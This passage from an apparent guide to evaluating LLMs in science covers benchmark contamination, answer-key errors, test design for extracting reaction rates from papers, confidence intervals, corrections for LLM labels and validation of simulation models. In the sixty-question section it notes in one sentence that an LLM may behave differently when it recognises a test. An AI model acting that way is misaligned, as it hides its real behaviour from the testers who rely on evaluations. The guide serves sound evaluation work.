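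First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems for 1,888 dollars, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for 36 dollars. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none. First Proof concludes that the leading systems have improved. But the problems were different this time, and with only ten in each batch, a gain of two problems is a rough measure of progress.

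These scores don't measure the share of all research problems that an LLM can solve. The models in the pre-tests had failed on all ten problems of the second batch, so the set was harder than a random sample would have been. The problems are also hard to replace, because Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, and publication makes them unsuitable for another sealed test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused the second batch to test automatic proof checkers, but had to block GitHub and First Proof's website and check which pages the agents had visited.

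### Contamination and data leakage

Contamination raises a score because an LLM can recall answers that it couldn't have worked out. Suppose an LLM gets 70% of fresh questions right, and its training data contain the answers to 30% of a test. If it remembers all of those and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 30% + 0.7 × 70%, or 79%.

Answers can leak even from private tests. When the First Proof team tried out its first questions, it turned off data sharing but noted that Google still kept chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred expert-written problems, is mostly private, but OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Labels in a prompt can also reveal an answer, so *NumTrace* (2026), which tests LLMs on financial documents, renames identifiers that could show what the question is looking for and checks every prompt automatically.

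The counterpart in SciML is data leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. Suppose a glaciologist has daily speeds for 20 glaciers and sets aside a random fifth of the days for testing. The training data will usually contain the day before or after each test day on the same glacier, so a network can score well by interpolating and still fail on a new glacier. She should set aside four whole glaciers instead.

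In a 2023 survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. When they corrected such errors in studies that predicted civil wars, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method.

The refrigerant company could make the same mistake if a laboratory published one measurement twice, first in a short letter and later in a full article. If the chemists use the letter as an example in the prompt and the article in the test, the LLM will have already seen the answer. They should use all of a laboratory's papers on a given compound either in the prompt or in the test, but not in both.

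### How far scores fall, and how to detect contamination

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,000 new problems to match GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic questions. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but many of the strongest showed little sign of a drop. High scores on fresh questions are still possible today. For example, ProofCouncil could not have memorised its nine proofs, because nobody had published them.

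Altered questions can also lower scores because they are more confusing than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, also in 2024, added one irrelevant clause to arithmetic problems, and scores fell by up to 65%. The added confusion means this drop doesn't measure contamination alone. Both studies used older models, and current ones may behave differently.

All the usual ways of detecting contamination have limits:

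| Check | What would suggest contamination | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Write new questions of the same kind | A lower score on the new ones | The new questions may be harder |
| Change names or numbers in an old question | The LLM returns the old answer | The change may make the question ambiguous |
| Show half a question and ask for the rest | The LLM completes it word for word | An LLM may know the answer but not the wording |
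| Search the training text | The search finds the question | Providers seldom release the text, and a search can miss paraphrases |
| Compare the question's date with the end of the training data | The question is older | A newer question may have circulated earlier as a preprint or talk |
| Read the log of an agent's actions | The agent opened a page with the answer | The log doesn't reveal what was in the training data |

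Changing the numbers works especially well for testing extraction. The rate constant for the common refrigerant HFC-134a is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and an LLM may have learned this from many sources. Suppose the chemists change the value to 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ wherever it appears in a copy of a paper. If the LLM still returns 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, it recalled the number or took it from somewhere else. A test on unaltered papers about well-known compounds would miss this problem, which would cause errors on obscure compounds.

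### What a wrong answer key does to a score

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, an LLM that gets every question right scores 90%, and one that gets 95% right scores about 85.5%, assuming its mistakes never match those in the key. An LLM that has memorised the key scores 100%, so a faulty key can rank a contaminated LLM above a perfect one.

Even carefully prepared answer keys can contain many errors. Experts write FrontierMath's problems, and each answer is a number or formula that a computer can mark. Yet in June 2026, Epoch AI, the research institute that runs FrontierMath, published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

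In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that uses automated tests as its answer key. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that reject correct programs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

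The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose its sample from those that models failed. Such an audit is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong programs, since models tend to pass them. If the chemists rechecked only the papers where the LLM disagreed with their key, they would similarly miss errors in the key that matched the LLM's answers, so they should also recheck a random sample of the papers where it agreed.

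The company accepts at most 1% wrong values, so its answer key has to be very accurate. If the key is wrong for 1% of the papers, a perfect LLM will appear to reach that limit. Two chemists who read each paper separately can avoid most errors. If each misreads 2% of the papers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 4 papers in 10,000, and a third chemist can settle the disagreements. But if a scan is blurred, both may misread the exponent in the same way.

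### Quiz questions and research tasks

A correct and secret answer key is of little use if the questions don't resemble the real ones. To build the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*) started with research projects that experts considered worthwhile, divided them into typical scenarios, and collected 1,125 questions from those scenarios. An expert panel had to agree that each question was valid and its answer correct.

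The highest model scores were 0.60 in chemistry and physics, 0.71 in biology and 0.75 in materials science. GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science quiz. Scores also varied widely between the tasks behind each average. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule but only 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. A chemist would therefore learn almost nothing from the GPQA-Diamond score about how well GPT-5 works out structures from spectra.

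The gap may exist partly because the questions are harder, rather than because they are connected to research, and the models date from 2025. Newer models still perform unevenly. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), which tests agents on research campaigns, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three trials on a nuclease (an enzyme that cuts DNA or RNA) but in only one of three on propylene. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate precisely.

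Even questions from the right scenario only approximate the actual work. Song, Lu and colleagues also had LLMs work on whole projects, and some did well despite low scores on the relevant scenarios. The refrigerant company can avoid this problem by testing the LLM on whole papers from its collection instead of tidy paragraphs.

The study also gives a reason not to let several LLMs vote on the answer key. On four of 22 questions about making porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, the best models from four providers all made the same mistake. A majority vote would have put those four mistakes into the key.

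### Questions without an ordinary answer

Some papers in the company's collection will not contain the number it wants. One might report reactions with chlorine atoms instead of OH. If the chemists ask for the OH rate in that paper, the question has a false premise, and the right reply is that the paper doesn't report one. In another, the exponent may be illegible, so the right reply is that the rate can't be determined. Without questions like these, a test doesn't penalise an LLM that always returns a number.

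The marking should also give no answer a higher score than a wrong one. First Proof introduced negative marks in its third batch, with scores from −1 to 1. Suppose a right answer earns 1, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. An LLM with a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it answers, so it should answer only if p is above one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system from Anthropic, withheld five of its ten proofs and that three of the five it submitted were correct.

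The company needs a much stricter rule. A wrong value can cost 4,000 dollars. If the LLM gives no value, a chemist has to read the paper, which costs perhaps 40 dollars. The LLM should therefore decline whenever its probability of being wrong is above 1%.

### Keeping some questions back

The chemists will probably try many prompts and keep the one with the highest score, which will be partly due to luck. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 50 questions, and each prompt would be right 90% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best prompt will score about 97% on average. In practice the prompts will often fail on the same questions, which reduces this inflation without eliminating it.

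The company should therefore split every kind of test question into a calibration set and a validation set, as it did with its papers. A colleague should keep the validation set and run it only after the chemists have settled on a prompt.

### Sixty questions for the reaction rates

A set of 60 questions could look like this:

| Questions | Source of the answer | For choosing prompts | Held back |
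|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary papers, drawn at random | Two chemists read each paper | 8 | 16 |
| Old scans | Two chemists, using the best available copy | 3 | 7 |
| Invented passages with random rates and varied units | The program that generates them | 4 | 4 |
| Real papers with a changed number | The chemist who made the change | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that measured no OH rate | Two chemists check the whole paper | 2 | 4 |
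| Papers with an illegible rate | Two chemists agree that nobody can read it | 1 | 3 |
| The company's unpublished reports | Its own laboratory | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 20 | 40 |

The real papers used to choose prompts come from the 50 the company set aside for calibration, and the held-back papers come from the other 950. For each question, the chemists record the answer, its units and the sentence or table cell that contains it. They give the files neutral names and store the answer key where the LLM's tools can't access it. The questions should look like everyday requests, partly because an LLM may behave differently when it recognises a test. The two unpublished reports should go only to a provider that agrees not to keep them.

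The chemists also need a rule for marking answers. NumTrace accepts a reported number if it matches the source after multiplication by a thousand, a million or a billion, since financial tables often print amounts in thousands. For rate constants, such a rule would accept 10⁻¹¹ when the correct value is 10⁻¹⁴. The company should keep its own tolerance of 10%, which would reject that answer.

A correct number isn't quite enough either. In one NumTrace example, GPT-6 Astra copied a number of shares exactly from the row for one member of a group. The number passed, although the LLM described it incorrectly. Similarly, a paper on reaction rates may list the researchers' own measurement next to an older one from another laboratory, and the two may differ by only 5%. The chemists should therefore mark the quoted sentence as well as the number.

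They should report each group of questions separately, because difficult papers make up a larger share of the set than of the real collection. Suppose the LLM gets all 16 held-back ordinary papers right and 5 of the 7 old scans. That is 21 of 23, or 91%. But if only a tenth of the company's papers are old scans, the expected success rate across the collection is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 71%, or about 97%.

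Sixty questions are too few to show that the LLM meets the 1% limit. Even if it got all 40 held-back questions right, the company would still need a random sample of several hundred papers. But if the LLM returns numbers for papers that contain none, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ where the page has 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, the chemists can fix the prompt or change the model before they read the larger sample.

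## What a score on known questions supports

Suppose the refrigerant company's chemists draw 60 papers at random and the LLM gets 54 of the rate constants right, a score of 90%. On another 60 papers it might have scored 85% or 95%. The chemists want to know its success rate on the whole collection, and this sample only narrows that to between about 80% and 95%.

### From a score to an interval

That range is a 95% confidence interval. If the chemists drew sample after sample and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. The textbook formula is

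p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. For 54 out of 60 it gives 82% to 98%. The formula is fine for thousands of questions but unreliable for a few dozen, especially when the score is high. If the LLM gets all 60 right, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, as if 60 questions could prove that the LLM never fails.

The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem:

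[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 80% to 95% for a score of 54 out of 60, and 94% to 100% for 60 out of 60. It is close to the interval from the textbook formula after adding two right and two wrong answers to the results.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many tests of 100 questions and found that the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that with high success rates and fewer than 50 texts, the textbook intervals in some cases contained the true value 60% of the time or less.

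Anglin also calculates how many questions a tester needs. If an LLM is right about 90% of the time, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 40 questions, five points requires 145, and two and a half requires 562. Halving the margin requires roughly four times as many questions. The questions must be of the kind being measured, so if the chemists want the success rate on old scans to within five points, they need about 145 old scans. If old scans make up a tenth of the collection, a simple random sample would need about 1,450 papers to include that many.

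### The rule of three

When the LLM makes no errors at all, the chemists can work out what that supports without a table. If its true error rate is p, the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. They look for the error rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No errors in 60 questions still allows an error rate of about 5%, and no errors in 300 allows about 1%. (The Wilson interval for 60 out of 60 allows 6%, because it is two-sided and so leaves a smaller chance of error at each end.)

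If the LLM makes a few errors, the chemists need more questions to support the same limit:

| Errors found | Questions needed to show an error rate below 5% | Questions needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

An LLM that meets the company's 1% limit can still fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 papers without an error. The chemists may therefore want to plan for 773 papers and allow up to three errors.

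They should choose the row before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 papers, find one error, and decide to read another 174 to reach the next row. An LLM with an error rate of exactly 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. The same problem arises when testers stop because an interval looks narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

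The company also needs fewer error-free papers because its total number of papers is finite. To show that at most ten of the 950 papers have wrong values, it needs 226 instead of 299.

### Random and independent questions

These calculations assume that the chemists drew the questions at random from the ones they care about. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this assumption explicit by treating a test's questions as a sample from an infinite set of similar ones. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for errors in the answer key or a different mix of questions in actual use.

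The calculations also assume that the questions are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the 60 papers come from 12 laboratories, with five papers each, and each laboratory always lays out its tables in the same way. If the LLM misreads one of a laboratory's tables, it will probably misread the others. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

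Here B is the number of questions in each family and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With B = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 60 papers provide as much information as 20 independent ones. The interval for a score of 90% widens from 80–95% to 70–97%. Anglin recommends a further adjustment when there are few families, which widens the interval to 67–98% for 12 laboratories.

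Real tests show effects of this size. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for which questions shared a passage tripled the standard error. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), many trials shared a prompt and a game, and accounting for this widened the intervals by a median factor of 4.1.

Running the same 60 questions five times has a similar limitation, because it produces 300 answers to only 60 questions. Repetition does average out the randomness in the LLM's replies. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds.

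### Comparing prompts and reporting the best one

Chemists choosing between two prompts should compare them paper by paper. Suppose prompt A gets 285 of 300 papers right and prompt B gets 275. If the scores came from different papers, the interval for the difference would run from −0.6 to 7.3 percentage points, so B might be as good as A. But if both prompts ran on the same papers, and only A was right on 12 and only B was right on 2, the interval would be 0.9 to 5.7 points. It is narrower because the prompts mostly succeed and fail on the same papers, and the paired comparison removes that shared variation.

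Picking the best of many prompts also undermines the rule of three, because luck inflates the winner's score. Suppose the company tries 20 prompts on 60 questions and each has a true error rate of 5%. Each prompt has a 4.6% chance of a perfect score. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score is 61%. Someone who saw only the winner would apply the rule of three and be too confident that its error rate is below 5%.

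The chemists can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk by the number of prompts. For 20 prompts, they solve (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and get p ≈ 6/60, so a perfect score for the best prompt supports only an error rate below about 10%. This correction works even if the prompts tend to fail on the same questions. Testing the winning prompt on 60 fresh questions is better, since a perfect score on those would again support the 5% limit. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) likewise has separate steps for exploring prompts, selecting one and evaluating it.

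### Correcting the average of a large batch

Often nobody needs the individual answers. A researcher may have an LLM label 10,000 newspaper articles as hostile to a policy or not, and want only the share that are hostile. People can't read all 10,000, but they can label a few hundred themselves and use those labels to correct the LLM's estimate of the share.

Suppose the LLM marks 30% of 10,000 unchecked articles as hostile. On a separate random sample of 200 articles from the same collection, people and the LLM label every article independently:

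| | LLM: hostile | LLM: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hostile | 46 | 4 | 50 (25%) |
| People: not hostile | 16 | 134 | 150 (75%) |
| Total | 62 (31%) | 138 (69%) | 200 |

The LLM has 8% false positives and 2% false negatives, as shares of all 200 articles, so it overstates the proportion by six points. The researcher subtracts this from the 30% and gets 24%. In general,

corrected share = f + (h − m)

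where f is the LLM's share on the unchecked articles, and h and m are the people's and the LLM's shares on the checked ones. This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023.

To find the interval, the researcher subtracts the LLM's label from the people's for each checked article. The difference is −1 for 16 articles, +1 for 4 and 0 for the other 180, and its variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. The standard error is

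√(0.0964/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/10,000) = 0.022

and 1.96 times that is about 4.4 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels without correction | 30% | 29% to 31% |
| 200 human labels alone | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| LLM labels with correction | 24% | 20% to 28% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but the corrected estimate lies far outside it. Having the LLM label a million articles would narrow it further without moving it towards 24%, because the interval accounts only for which articles happened to be collected, not for the LLM's mistakes. The human labels alone give a valid interval, but it is wide enough to include 30%. Without the LLM, people would have to read about 370 articles to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one.

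The correction helps only if the difference between the LLM's labels and the human labels varies less than the human labels themselves. When the label is rare, this may not be true even for an accurate LLM. Suppose only 2% of articles call for violence and the LLM is wrong about 5% of the time, mostly with false positives. With 200 checked articles, the human labels alone give a margin of error of about two percentage points, but the corrected estimate has a margin of three, so the researcher would do better to ignore the LLM.

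*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which includes a number λ for how much weight to put on the LLM:

corrected share = λf + (h − λm)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. For the newspaper articles, the best value is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 24.3% and a slightly narrower interval than before. With a suitable λ, the variance is never larger than with human labels alone, at least if the researcher doesn't have to estimate λ from a small sample.

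Researchers can also plan the number of human labels in advance, using the formulas and software in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). For a margin of two points on the newspaper articles, the simple correction needs about 1,160 human labels, compared with 1,800 without the LLM.

### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes a similar correction article by article. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, describe the standard method, which replaces each label with

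g + (R/π)(y − g)

where g is a prediction of the human label, R is 1 if people checked the article and 0 if they didn't, π is the probability that they would check it, and y is the human label.

Here g is the LLM's label. People checked 200 of 10,200 articles, so π is 1/51 and each checked article stands for 51. An unchecked article keeps the LLM's label of 0 or 1. A checked false positive gets 1 + 51 × (0 − 1), or −50, and a checked false negative gets 51. The LLM marked 3,062 articles as hostile. Correcting the 16 false positives subtracts 816, and correcting the 4 false negatives adds 204. The estimate is therefore 2,450 hostile articles out of 10,200, or 24.0%.

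The weights let people check a larger share of some articles than of others. They might read one in ten of the articles that the LLM marked hostile and one in a hundred of the rest, and weight the corrections by 10 and 100. They have to know each article's probability of being checked, and none can be zero. The formula doesn't work if people just pick the articles that look doubtful.

The method usually learns g from the checked articles instead of using the LLM's label directly. People agreed with 46 of the LLM's 62 "hostile" labels, so g becomes 0.74 for articles the LLM labels "hostile" and 0.03 for the rest. The estimate is then 0.30 × 0.74 + 0.70 × 0.03, or 24.3%, the same as with λ = 0.7. In practice, researchers fit each article's prediction on data that excludes that article.

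Most researchers use these methods to compare groups, where small errors can do more damage. Suppose two newspapers are equally hostile, but the LLM wrongly marks 1% of one paper's articles and 7% of the other's because the second uses more sarcasm. The LLM is right on 96% of the articles but produces a false six-point difference between the papers. With 5,000 articles from each paper, that difference is more than six times its standard error. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same point about LLMs with 95% accuracy. Correcting the overall average wouldn't remove the false difference. The researcher needs human labels from both newspapers to see that the error rates differ.

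### How often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying the political leaning of a party manifesto, and had 18 LLMs label the texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

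They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. They tested each one once with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the LLM labels gave a significant difference where the human labels didn't, gave none where the human labels did, or gave one in the opposite direction.

| Model | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
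|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 34.5% | 5.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The smallest Llama model did about as badly as random labels. Even the best models were wrong for nearly one hypothesis in three, and when GPT-4o found a real difference, its estimate of the size of that difference was off by 40% on average.

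A score on known questions was a weak guide to the risk of wrong conclusions. On one task, the accuracy score (weighted F1, which combines missed and false labels) was 96%, but 16% of the conclusions were wrong. Conclusions were least reliable near the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05, where error rates approached 70%.

The 31% includes cases in which the human labels give p = 0.04 and the LLM labels give p = 0.06. A second set of human-labelled texts would produce some of these reversals too. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates remain largely stable when they allow for this uncertainty. The models are also old, and newer ones may make fewer labelling errors, although the risk was 36.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and still 31.6% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

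Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no true difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. For 68.3% of those where there was a true difference, at least one combination reversed it. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they try. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes committing to an analysis that will use the next LLM to be released, so that nobody can try out its labels beforehand.

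### When human labels alone do better

Baumann and colleagues also compared ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. With 100 human labels and no LLM, the analysis found false differences in about 10% of cases. Replacing 100 of the LLM's labels with human ones and leaving the rest uncorrected produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning reduced them considerably. A related method called confidence-driven inference, which sends people the texts that the LLM is likely to get wrong, reduced them to the intended 5%. But with these corrections, the analysis missed real differences more often than with the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points.

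With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels and ignoring the LLM gave the lowest overall risk of any method, about 20%. Part of the reason may be that many of the collections were small. In some tasks the human sample was up to 70% of all the texts, and labelling that much of a collection usually leads to the same conclusion as labelling all of it. The result therefore applies less clearly to a researcher who can check only 200 of 10,000 articles.

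Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested newer LLMs on three collections. They estimated differences between groups and measured the typical error in percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, with one category per text, the errors were:

| Method | News opinion | Hate speech | Protest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM labels without correction | 12.27 | 3.26 | 3.41 |
| Prediction-powered correction | 12.40 | 6.25 | 5.40 |
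| Design-based supervised learning | 11.51 | 4.81 | 4.40 |
| Human labels alone | 12.35 | 5.23 | 5.19 |

Wang and Li used the simple version of the prediction-powered correction, which puts full weight on the LLM. It did worse than human labels alone on all three collections, and it also did worse for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on hate speech and protest reports. Design-based supervised learning, which learns how much weight the LLM deserves, did better than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and collection.

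The uncorrected labels had the smallest error on two of the collections in the table, because the LLM's bias there happened to be smaller than the noise that a few hundred human labels add. A researcher can't rely on this, because nobody knows the size of the bias without human labels, and the uncorrected interval doesn't account for it.

Wang and Li also had the LLMs return a probability for each category. Using these probabilities instead of the most likely category reduced the error of the prediction-powered correction by 3% to 21%. This requires little more than a change to the prompt.

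### When the human labels are wrong too

All these corrections move the estimate towards the human labels. If people misread sarcasm as often as the LLM does, the corrected share will be as wrong as the share based on their labels.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the errors in human labels into three parts: the difficulty of the item, the lasting habits of the person, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. They found evidence of all three in a set of sentences that several people had labelled. The remedy depends on the source of the error. A second chemist will probably catch a slip the first made late in the day, or a habit of copying the rate at the wrong temperature, but a blurred exponent needs a better scan. With labels such as "hostile", people may also disagree because the word means different things to them, so there may be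 no single right answer.

Chew and Williams deal with the common case in which ordinary readers label a sample and an expert decides the final label for part of it. Suppose an expert rereads a random 50 of the 200 newspaper articles and changes three labels to "hostile" and one to "not hostile". The readers' labels therefore put the hostile share four points too low among those 50, so the corrected estimate rises from 24% to 28%. The interval becomes much wider, roughly 19% to 37%, because the second correction is based on only 50 articles.

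Their method predicts the expert's label from the LLM's and readers' labels, then corrects the predictions using the articles the expert read. In simulations and on comments from Wikipedia discussions, the typical error was 10% to 17% smaller than with the expert's labels alone, provided that the other labels contained useful information.

The expert can concentrate on articles the readers disagree about, but also has to read some they agree on. Similarly, the refrigerant company's chemists should recheck some papers on which the LLM matched their answer key.

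Labels from several LLMs can't easily replace the human labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to correct an estimate using several imperfect sets of labels and no human ones. The method assumes that the labellers' errors are unrelated among texts with the same true label and recorded features. If three LLMs all misread the same sarcastic headlines, and no recorded feature marks the sarcasm, their agreement will make them appear more accurate than they are.

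### Accepting, correcting or checking every item

The choice depends mainly on whether the decision uses the individual labels or only their average.

| What to do | When |
|---|---|
| Accept the batch | The decision uses individual labels, and the upper limit on the error rate, from a random sample, is below the threshold set in advance |
| Correct the estimate | The decision uses only a share, an average or a difference between groups, and people can label a random sample from every group |
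| Check every item | The decision uses individual labels, and the upper limit on the error rate multiplied by the cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of a check |

If correction gives a wider interval than the human labels alone, the researcher should use the human labels alone.

A wrong value can cost the refrigerant company $4,000, and reading a paper costs about $40. After 60 papers without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 5%, for an expected cost of up to $200 per paper, so the chemists should read every paper. After 300 without an error, the upper limit falls to 1%, or $40 per paper, and they can accept the batch. They should still read any paper where a mistake could cost much more, for example by leading the company to drop a valuable compound.

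Correcting the average doesn't make any single label more reliable. Judging by the checked sample, about 770 of the 3,000 unchecked newspaper articles that the LLM marked as hostile are probably not hostile, and about 200 of the other 7,000 probably are. The correction subtracts the difference from the number marked hostile, but it doesn't identify the mislabeled articles. An editor who wants to reply only to hostile articles would still have to read all 3,000 to find them, and would miss the 200 that the LLM didn't mark.

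## Validating a model against measurements

Someone who gets a simulation model from an LLM needs measurements to find out how far off the model is, just as the researcher with the newspaper articles needed human labels to find out how far off the LLM's average was. Jakeman and colleagues divide validation into three steps: calibrate the model on one set of measurements, compare its predictions with a second set collected for that purpose, and quantify the uncertainty of its predictions in the conditions where people will use it.

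### Calibrating and comparing

Suppose an LLM has written a program for the glacier formula that leaves out sliding, and a glaciologist wants to use it on the glacier that moves 90 metres a year where the ice is 200 metres thick.

1. She calibrates the program by raising A until it gives 90.
2. Ten years later the ice has thinned to 190 metres. With A unchanged, the program predicts 73 metres a year, but new stakes show 82.
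3. She compares this error of about 11% with the largest error her intended use allows, which she had set at 5%. The program fails.

If she had fitted A to both sets of stakes at once, neither error would have exceeded 6%, but she would have had no measurements left for a test.

After a failure, Jakeman and colleagues recommend collecting more calibration data or changing the model. With a learned model, she could also add training data. She sets A back to its textbook value, which accounts for 44 metres a year, and adds a sliding term for the other 46. The program now predicts 82 metres a year for the thinner ice. But she added the term because she had seen the measured 82, so the next test needs a new measurement, such as next year's stakes.

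### Predicting outside the measured range

The textbook value of A is uncertain too. If it could be 20% higher or lower for this glacier, several versions of the model fit the first stakes exactly:

| A | Deformation at 200 m | Sliding | Speed at 200 m | Speed at 190 m | Speed at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 35 | 55 | 90 | 83 | 66 |
| Textbook value | 44 | 46 | 90 | 82 | 60 |
| 20% higher | 53 | 37 | 90 | 80 | 54 |

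Where the ice is 190 metres thick, the three versions differ by only 3 metres a year, so stake measurements with an error of 2 metres can barely distinguish them. Where it is 150 metres thick, they differ by 12 metres a year. The glaciologist should therefore report a range of 54 to 66 metres a year for the thinner ice, not 60. Jakeman and colleagues recommend Bayesian calibration because it gives a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single best fit.

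They list four sources of uncertainty that affect any simulation, and two more that SciML adds:

| Source | Example on the glacier | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | The grid is too coarse | All |
| Inputs | Nobody knows exactly how thick the ice will be in 2050 | All |
| Parameters | A could be 20% lower | All |
| Model structure | Sliding speeds up as meltwater increases, but the model keeps it constant | All |
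| Sampling error | A network learned from 500 runs of the program, and another 500 would have produced a different network | Added by SciML |
| Optimisation error | Training stopped at a fit that is good only compared with nearby ones | Added by SciML |

Learned models that training can fit exactly, such as polynomials, have almost no optimisation error.

To combine the uncertainties, a modeller can draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, run the model, repeat this thousands of times and report the spread. If the thickness in 2050 is uncertain by 10 metres, the predicted speed is uncertain by about 4 metres a year. If this is unrelated to the uncertainty of 6 metres a year from A, the combined uncertainty is √(6² + 4²), or about 7 metres a year. If the glaciologist replaces the program with a network whose predictions vary by 2 metres a year between training runs, the total barely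 increases.

The 7 doesn't include the error from keeping the sliding constant. Model structure error is hard to express as a range of values, and measurements rarely cover all the conditions in which a model will be used. Jakeman and colleagues report some progress for models that embed a less reliable part in well-established physical equations, but consider the problem largely unsolved for purely learned models. Passing validation therefore isn't enough to accept a purely learned model, because acceptance has to depend on the accuracy expected in the application domain.

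### Comparing the model with a strong alternative

A model can pass validation and still not be worth using. For example, a network that predicts next year's glacier speed to within 3% is unnecessary if using this year's speed as the prediction is accurate to within 2%. A baseline is the method that a new one is compared with, and a weak baseline makes the new method look better than it is.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined how common weak baselines were in research on solving fluid equations. They require a fair comparison to follow two rules:

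- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal runtime.
- The conventional method must be an efficient one for that equation.

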